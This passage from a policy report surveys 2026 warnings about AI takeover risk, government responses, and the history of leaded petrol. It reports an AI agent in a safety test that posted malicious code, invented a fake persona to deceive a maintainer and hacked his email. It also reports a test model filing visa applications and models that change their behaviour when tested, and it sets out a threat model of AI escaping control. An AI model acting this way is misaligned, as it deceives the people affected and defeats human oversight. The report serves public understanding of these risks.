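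Coxon reported less misconduct than the size of the reaction suggests. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, but he feared it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He left after only four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he could not profit from talking up the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

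A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that he mainly asked other researchers to consider whether to "call for different conditions". But The Rundown AI reports that he also wanted a coordinated slowdown, and thought that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Two of his former colleagues backed him within a day, which made the story bigger. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity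 that more senior employees were more concerned.

Hubinger also said, according to The Rundown AI, that today's models are low-risk and that the danger lies in systems that improve themselves. This makes his estimate hard to test. Good behaviour by current models is weak evidence against it, and their break-ins are weak evidence for it, because he expects the danger to come from much more capable systems. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) rightly points out that his figure was a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. One of them, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing, though he expects AI to cause other kinds of harm.

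### Paul Christiano's lectures

The most fully argued warning came from Paul Christiano in November 2026. He had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Later he tested frontier models for the US government. By the time he spoke, he sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and on its Safety and Security Committee. He gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto and, days later, a long podcast interview in which he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

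Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems permanently disempower humanity. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) called it "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". This corresponds to the "strict" degree of loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe. He thinks most people could die in a takeover, but his definition does not require their deaths, so his figures and Hubinger's are about different events.

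In the September statement, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said the numbers stated his beliefs and were not the output of a model. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him in Toronto as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

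The headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turned his statement that the risk was more like 10% than 1% into an estimate of about 10%, more than double the September figure of 4%. But 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%, so he could have said the same thing in September. He probably did become more worried, since he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, but we can't tell from his words by how much.

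If only a superintelligent AI could take over within the year, his estimates of a takeover risk above 10% and a one in three chance of superintelligence imply that superintelligence built at full speed has more than a 30% chance of taking over (0.10 ÷ 0.33). He did not state this figure himself, but it fits his remark to Patel that no current method of controlling superintelligence has better than even odds of working.

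The mechanism has several steps:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. Each improvement then yields better automated researchers, and more of them. If this feedback outruns the growing difficulty of further progress and the shortage of computing power, the field could advance more in six months than it has in nearly a decade. Christiano expects the result to be superintelligence.
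3. Developers train these systems by rewarding them for success. A system that learns to seek reward may also learn to gather resources, hide what it has done and resist people who might interfere.
4. Tests do not reliably reveal this, because models notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour.
5. A system that wants to escape control recruits human allies and sets people with conflicting goals against each other. When a government tries to shut it down, it spreads confusion, so that a person on the street cannot tell whether the AI, the government or a company is at fault.

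Christiano offered one incident as evidence for the third step. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent (software that carries out long tasks by itself) posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer got in its way, it created a second persona, a supposed user of the product, to persuade him that the request was reasonable. It also hacked his email. So an agent can deceive people to finish a task it has been given, but the incident is not evidence that an agent would try to keep power over them afterwards, which is a much bigger step.

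The second step is even less certain. Christiano accepts that the evidence on the feedback is "very uncertain" and says only that the feedback might be strong enough. Unlike Good, he admits that he may be wrong, and he sets his probabilities accordingly.

His requests stem from a fear that AI developers may already be unable to slow down effectively. He sees a reasonable chance that within a year or two, AI progress will look risky enough for them to want to. Their security is too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing a model or the methods behind it, so a company that paused for safety might be overtaken by the thief. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on training methods.

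He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms "right now" until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly as many as 12. He conceded that few people share his view about algorithms, but thought a pause would probably happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a broader version of the proposal from the lectures, in which a slowdown means "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while safeguards improve.

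Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, says in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* that fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could slow the AI race if they agreed to. He adds that no company head wants to hear this, because they will consider only measures that also bind their rivals.

### How the requests changed

| Date | Who spoke | Probability or date | What they asked for |
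|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Over 31,000 signatories of the pause letter | None | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Over 350 experts and executives, including three company heads | None | A "global priority", with no measure |
| October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities | None in the statement | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it |
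| July 2026 | Over 1,300 staff of AI companies | None | US support for international tools to slow development |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | "By the end of the decade" | A coordinated slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving models |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Above 10% within a decade (extinction) | No measure in the reply that Axios quotes |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano, in writing | 4% in one year, 15% in three (takeover) | Stronger safety measures and international coordination |
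| 2026 | Geoffrey Irving | Superintelligence in two to three years | Governments to slow the race now |
| November 2026 | Paul Christiano, in speech | Nearer 10% than 1% in one year; well above 10% at full speed | No better training algorithms until security is fixed, and no larger models for now |

The earliest request was among the most specific, but the people it was aimed at ignored it and signed a vaguer one instead. The industry's warnings have since become comparably specific. In 2023 its leaders asked for AI risk to be made a priority. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that both companies wanted an international body able to slow development, and in November a member of OpenAI's safety committee named the kind of research that companies should stop.

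The requests with the most support inside the companies still demand the least of them. "Pacing the Frontier" asks a government to prepare for a slowdown that companies might one day accept. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This did not break any promise in the statement. Christiano asks for something that would be hard on companies now, and he says that few others share his position.

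His request would also be harder to enforce than the one in 2023. Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run from the chips and electricity it uses. But an improved algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads and a few files, so a company could keep working on it without inspectors knowing.

### Who noticed, and who accepted

By the autumn of 2026, almost everyone in politics and technology had noticed the warnings. Public attention surged after Coxon's post and grew further when company heads called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that few of Coxon's claims were new. But models had recently broken into real companies, and now a senior colleague who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

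The people who build the technology have gone furthest in accepting the warning. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Pachocki have all put their names to some version of it. Some politicians accept it too. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the recent incidents a "warning shot to us all".

The Trump administration's position is harder to classify. On the day Coxon's post appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He did not deny that AI might escape control, but said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

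## What have governments done in response?

Governments began to respond within months of the 2023 statements. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. On the scale of five degrees, they had accepted the warning. They promised little beyond studying the risk together and meeting again, but the joint study did go ahead and produced the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads.

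In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made commitments much stronger than the Bletchley Declaration, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, to say what level of risk it would find intolerable, and to stop developing a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own limit and decides for itself whether a model exceeds it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025; the other eight faced no penalty.

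Governments could have checked those frameworks at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but none did. The French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and its declaration was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. About 60 countries signed. Britain and the United States refused, Britain partly because it found the text too weak on national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration that was mainly about access to AI and economic development. Its commitments are voluntary, and it contains little about catastrophe.

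The United Nations has set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies, and it does not cover military AI. It can help governments notice a danger, which is the lowest degree of heeding it, but it has no power to make them act.

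### The testing bodies

Britain used the Bletchley summit to launch an AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Its staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. The new name worried many safety researchers, but the institute kept testing models for risks involving weapons, hacking and loss of control.

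The US Commerce Department founded its own institute at the same time and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and also tasked it with defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Tom's Hardware relays a New York Times report that the administration had sidelined it. But in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and said it had renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects CAISI to play a meaningful part in future reviews because so much of the government's expertise is there.

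Both bodies carry out real tests, so this part of the response has reached the fifth degree without passing through the fourth. Because no law requires companies to cooperate, they can stop whenever they like. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The reason may be a US government testing framework that has not been published. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), nobody outside knows whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

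### Washington and the states, 2023 to 2025

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had been in force for almost fifteen months, and Congress did not vote on its adoption or its repeal.

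In California the legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It was the most demanding AI safety bill that any American legislature had approved. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations would have had to:

- write a safety plan and follow it
- be able to shut the model down completely
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents within 72 hours
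- keep back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million

California's SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of the largest AI models for violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the legislature passed it. He said that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection is an odd reason for a veto, since it supports covering more models. The second is sensible for something like a hospital chatbot, but much weaker for a model that can help design a pathogen, which is about as dangerous in a home as in a laboratory.

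Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice and in September 2025 signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the published safety plan, whistleblower protection and the reporting of serious incidents, but drops the shutdown requirement, the outside audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. In September 2026 Newsom restored a little of what was dropped by signing two laws under which the state will certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

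Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The act resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to supervise them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's stayed in force. In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which combined audits and incident reports with uniform national standards. The standards were meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules,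 according to the bill's summary (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

### The Trump administration's change of course

By then the administration was interfering with AI companies more than Biden had. It changed its mind because of hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 2 June Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which companies may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers based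 on their cyber abilities. The order would therefore not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public altogether. According to DW, the department lifted the controls about three weeks later, after the company agreed to conditions that included actively looking for security problems. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none needed to. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad launch.

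In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that this is in effect a licensing system, with no law behind it and no published standard. The think tank is left-leaning and critical of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument. OpenAI was free to refuse the request, but could hardly treat it as optional just after a rival had lost its two best products. Michael Daniel, a cybersecurity official under Obama, made a different criticism in CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* He said such limits gain little time because freely available and foreign models are only four to seven months behind the best American models, by the British institute's estimate. CyberScoop also found that the reports behind the June controls described abilities that older models already had.

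The administration finished its testing framework in August and kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October. Companies may well behave more carefully because of it, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

The autumn brought promises. On 29 September, after a month in which Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax", he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (An order of the same day told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in official American documents the phrase now covers a spam filter.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

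1. internal controls that watch what a model can do and whether it hacks into other systems
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an outside auditor
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them

Trump called this morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Vance praised the preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

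The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also write the standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows a weak rule. Still, these promises are better than the Asilomar principles were, because they have dates and journalists can check in January whether the companies kept them.

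A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should treat AI. It has commissioned a report on hacking, biological risks and "model control and accountability". Its members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

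### Three bills before Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the absence of legislation to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation.

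The bills have nevertheless become much more serious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three that matter most as of December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a big change from July.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest proposal, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would write last summer's informal system into law. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing.

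The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which in practice would let it forbid fully automated AI research. The act is the only one of the three that deals with the intelligence explosion that Good described and Christiano fears, and the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who released an outline of it with the offices of Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (2026) on 19 November.

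The SAFE AI Act's weakness is how long it would take to have an effect. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the other provisions would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, evaluators would arrive in the autumn of 2028. It will not pass this year. It is still a discussion draft, and any bill that has not passed by 3 January, when the present Congress ends, lapses and has to start again.

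### Europe and Asia

Since August 2025, the European Union's comprehensive AI Act has required companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to document them. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice sets out how to comply and lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must analyse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused but is still bound by the law.

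The EU postponed part of the AI Act in 2026. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, will now start in December 2027 or later instead of August 2026. These rules have little to do with catastrophe, though the delay was widely reported as Europe retreating on AI. The duties for the most capable models kept their date, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It appears not to have done so yet, which is unsurprising after four months because EU investigations of large companies usually take years.

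China requires companies to assess the security of a chatbot and register it with the authorities before offering it to the public, and hundreds of services have done so. On paper, this is the strictest pre-release control in any large country. The assessment mostly covers what the chatbot might say, especially about politics. It is therefore evidence that a state can enforce checks before release, but not that anyone has checked for catastrophic risks. Chinese officials have acknowledged those risks in principle, and a government-backed safety framework from 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it.

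South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has suspended fines for at least a year.

### What preparedness would consist of

Most proposals since 2023 focus on four measures: testing before release, incident reporting, the power to stop a model, and emergency plans for loss of control.

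**Testing before release** would mean that someone independent examines a model before anyone relies on it, and that a bad result has consequences. Nobody yet has both skilled testers and the legal right to access models. The American and British institutes have the testers, while the European AI Office has the legal right but much less experience. Government access 30 days before release would also come too late for incidents like several of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026, which happened while the companies were still testing the models themselves. Testers also have to cope with models that detect when they are being tested.

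**Incident reporting** is further along. California's Office of Emergency Services has taken reports from frontier developers since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU sets deadlines as short as two days for the worst cases. Most of what the public knows about AI incidents still comes from companies that chose to publish, and California's first public summary is not due until 2027.

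In October, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody was hurt and the department processed none of the applications, so California's law probably did not require a report. That law mainly covers death, injury and models that subvert their developer's controls. The Super Intelligence Force responded by declaring that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). One of the task force's vice chairs is still building the system that would receive the reports.

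**Governments have some power to stop a model.** In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of the world's most capable models off the market within days. But export controls restrict who may use a model. They were not written to make a company stop training one, or stop using it on its own computers inside the United States, where an AI system doing AI research would run. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model in Europe, but only once a company offers it there. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act is before Congress. None of these measures would help with a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are already on thousands of private computers, as with any open-weight release.

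**Emergency plans for loss of control** barely exist. A usable plan would say who declares the emergency, how investigators would find copies of the system, who can order a data centre or cloud company to disconnect, how hospitals and banks that depend on the same model would keep working, and which Chinese officials to contact. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined three scenarios for the US government: a system that escapes control, a foreign theft of a model, and a user who gets past a model's safeguards to build a biological weapon. It found gaps in the government's ability to detect and respond to such emergencies. A 2025 RAND report on loss of control incidents reached similar conclusions, including that governments and companies had no agreed way to tell that an incident had begun.

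Governments have made some preparations for related problems. The US cybersecurity agency held an exercise in 2024 in which government and industry staff practised responding to an AI-related security incident, and China's revised emergency plan of 2025 briefly mentions AI safety. No government appears to have published a plan for an AI system that acts against its operators and that they cannot switch off. Secret plans may exist, but most of the people who would have to carry them out work for cloud companies, power companies and hospitals, and they cannot rehearse plans they have not seen.

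### Where each measure stands

| Measure | Place | Status in December 2026 | Degree of heeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Signed; led to the International AI Safety Report | Accepted |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Twelve had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025 | Promised; partly in practice |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations (2025, 2026) | Dozens of countries | Voluntary, with little on catastrophe | Noticed |
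| UN scientific panel | United Nations | Members appointed in February 2026 | Noticed |
| AI Security Institute | Britain | Tests by agreement; reportedly losing access to new models | In practice, without a legal duty |
| CAISI | United States | Testing agreements with five companies | In practice, without a legal duty |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | United States | Rescinded in January 2025 | Required by law, then withdrawn |
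| Order of June 2026 and testing framework | United States | Officially voluntary; framework unpublished | Promised; partly in practice |
| White House accord (September 2026) | United States, six companies | First deadlines on 31 December | Promised |
| Task force's demand for incident reports | United States | No stated penalties; reporting system unfinished | Between promised and required by law |
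| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | United States | None is law | Accepted by their sponsors |
| Senate Bill 1047 (2024) | California | Vetoed | Accepted by the legislature |
| Senate Bill 53 (2025) | California | In force since January 2026 | Required by law; early practice |
| RAISE Act (2025) | New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Required by law |
| AI Act, duties for the most capable models | European Union | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Required by law; early practice |
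| Registration of chatbots | China | In force since 2023 | In practice, but mainly for content |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | In force since January 2026; fines suspended | Required by law |
| Emergency plan for loss of control | Nowhere in public | Researchers have described the gaps | Noticed |

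## How did warnings about leaded petrol, nuclear arms and pandemics go unheeded?

Governments were slow to act on expert warnings long before AI. Leaded petrol, nuclear arms and pandemics are useful comparisons because historians know how each case turned out and the main obstacle was different in each. It was a profitable industry for leaded petrol, rivalry between states for nuclear arms, and fading attention for pandemics. These cases are not a fair sample of all warnings, since people remember them partly because the warners were largely right.

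### Leaded petrol: the warnings

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from "knocking", or igniting too early in the cylinder. Engines could then run at higher compression and deliver more power, and a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that the additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005).

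Doctors had known for centuries that lead is a poison. The first specific warning about putting it in petrol came in October 1922, four months before GM began selling leaded petrol. William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He said that early production had already caused several serious cases of poisoning, and that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets.

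The official who received the letter wanted the Service to run experiments. According to Rosner and Markowitz in *A 'Gift of God'?*, the head of the division that would have done the work objected that it might take a year, and said that ordinary use of the petrol would show whether it was dangerous. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the industry instead. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would be free of detectable lead.

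GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the danger. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the bureau had agreed to submit every manuscript for comment, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, won the right to approve the manuscripts. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in internal letters, in case the letters reached a newspaper.

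In late October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Of the 49 people who processed tetraethyl lead there, five died and 35 others became seriously ill. Reporters then uncovered earlier deaths at GM's laboratory in Ohio and at a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, where lead had poisoned more than 300 workers in two years. The men called the Deepwater plant "the House of the Butterflies" because their poisoned colleagues snatched at insects that weren't there. Midgley, who had taken a long holiday in Florida a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning, blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the fluid in front of journalists to show that it was safe.

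New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal experiments had found no danger to the public. Critics, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, noted that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street.

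Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, made the most accurate forecast. He had refused GM's invitation to study the additive because the terms gave him too little freedom. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually and insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) dates this prediction to a speech in April 1925. Henderson wanted the government to keep such substances off the market until someone had proved them harmless, and complained that the authorities usually banned a substance only after it had killed a number of people.

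### The conference of 1925

Cumming brought the two sides together in Washington on 20 May 1925. The companies argued that leaded petrol was essential to industrial progress, that every innovation carries risks, and that the dead workers had been careless. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Hamilton disputed the claim that good discipline would solve the problem. A company might control conditions inside a factory, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?"

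She also urged the companies to find something else that stopped engine knock. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, told the conference that there was no practical substitute. Kovarik shows from company papers that GM had studied alcohol blends since 1916 and that Midgley privately called alcohol "the fuel of the future". It is unclear how much alcohol would have cost. Midgley said in 1921 that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, while the Ford company later reported 10 to 20 cents. Whatever the cost, the companies hid an option that the conference should have considered. The organisers had planned several days of discussion, partly about alternatives, but the meeting ended after one day.

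At first the critics seemed to have won, as Ethyl stopped selling leaded petrol and Cumming appointed a committee of university scientists to investigate. They had about seven months and studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom had used leaded petrol for two years. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, provided that the government regulated its sale. They added that longer use might cause chronic disease that their study could not detect, and urged Congress to fund more research.

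Sales resumed, but the research never happened. The Public Health Service recommended a maximum dose, and Ethyl quickly accepted it, which relieved the pressure for binding rules.

### Forty years of company science

For the next four decades, nearly all research on leaded petrol came from the companies that sold it. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that began with $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and GM. He held that lead in the body was natural, that the body could cope with it, that it did no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold.

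Kehoe's evidence had a basic flaw. The European Environment Agency explains that he first compared workers who handled the additive with workers in other jobs at the same plant. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he inferred that lead was normal and harmless. But the second group had also been breathing contaminated air, so the comparison could not reveal harm that lead did to both groups equally. Kehoe then found lead in farmers in a remote Mexican village and in their food, and took this as confirmation. This was good evidence that lead was almost everywhere, but not that it was safe.

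This flaw was very hard to correct because critics had to prove that leaded petrol harmed the public, and they had neither the money nor the data to do so. Regulators treated the lack of proof as evidence of safety. In 1930 a British committee that took advice from Kehoe and Cumming cleared leaded petrol. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising it, on the ground that it was entirely safe. At the peak, American petrol put about 250,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year.

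The challenge eventually came from an outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, who was using lead to measure the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, his equipment and even his hair kept contaminating his samples. To get a clean reading, he had to work out how much lead was natural. He found that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their distant ancestors, so the levels that Kehoe called normal were typical only of a polluted century.

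Patterson published his argument about lead in 1965. Kehoe, who reviewed the article for the journal, called him "woefully ignorant" and recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Patterson soon lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university pressed for his dismissal. But in 1966 a Senate committee heard both men, and the government began to take the risk from low doses of lead seriously.

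### Needleman and the phase-out

Public money for research on children and lead became available in the 1970s, for the first time since 1925. The pediatrician Herbert Needleman used it to collect milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Teeth store lead for years, so they recorded each child's past exposure better than a blood test, which mostly reflects recent exposure. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests and in the classroom. The European Environment Agency puts the average loss at 5 IQ points.

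Industry representatives dismissed that loss of IQ as small. It may be too small for a parent to notice in one child, but it matters a great deal across a population. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70, a level associated with severe difficulties, and the same share score above 130, a level considered exceptionally gifted. If the average falls to 95, the share below 70 roughly doubles to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls by more than half to about 1%.

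The phase-out had started because lead ruins catalytic converters, which GM announced in 1970 that it would fit to its cars to meet new clean-air rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate limit on health grounds, in case engineers later invented a converter that tolerated lead, and issued one in December 1973. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule, credit independent, peer-reviewed research with a critical role. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but in 1976 a higher court upheld the rule. The judges held that under the Clean Air Act, regulation should come before the harm and, with luck, prevent it, which was much the same principle Henderson had asked for in 1925.

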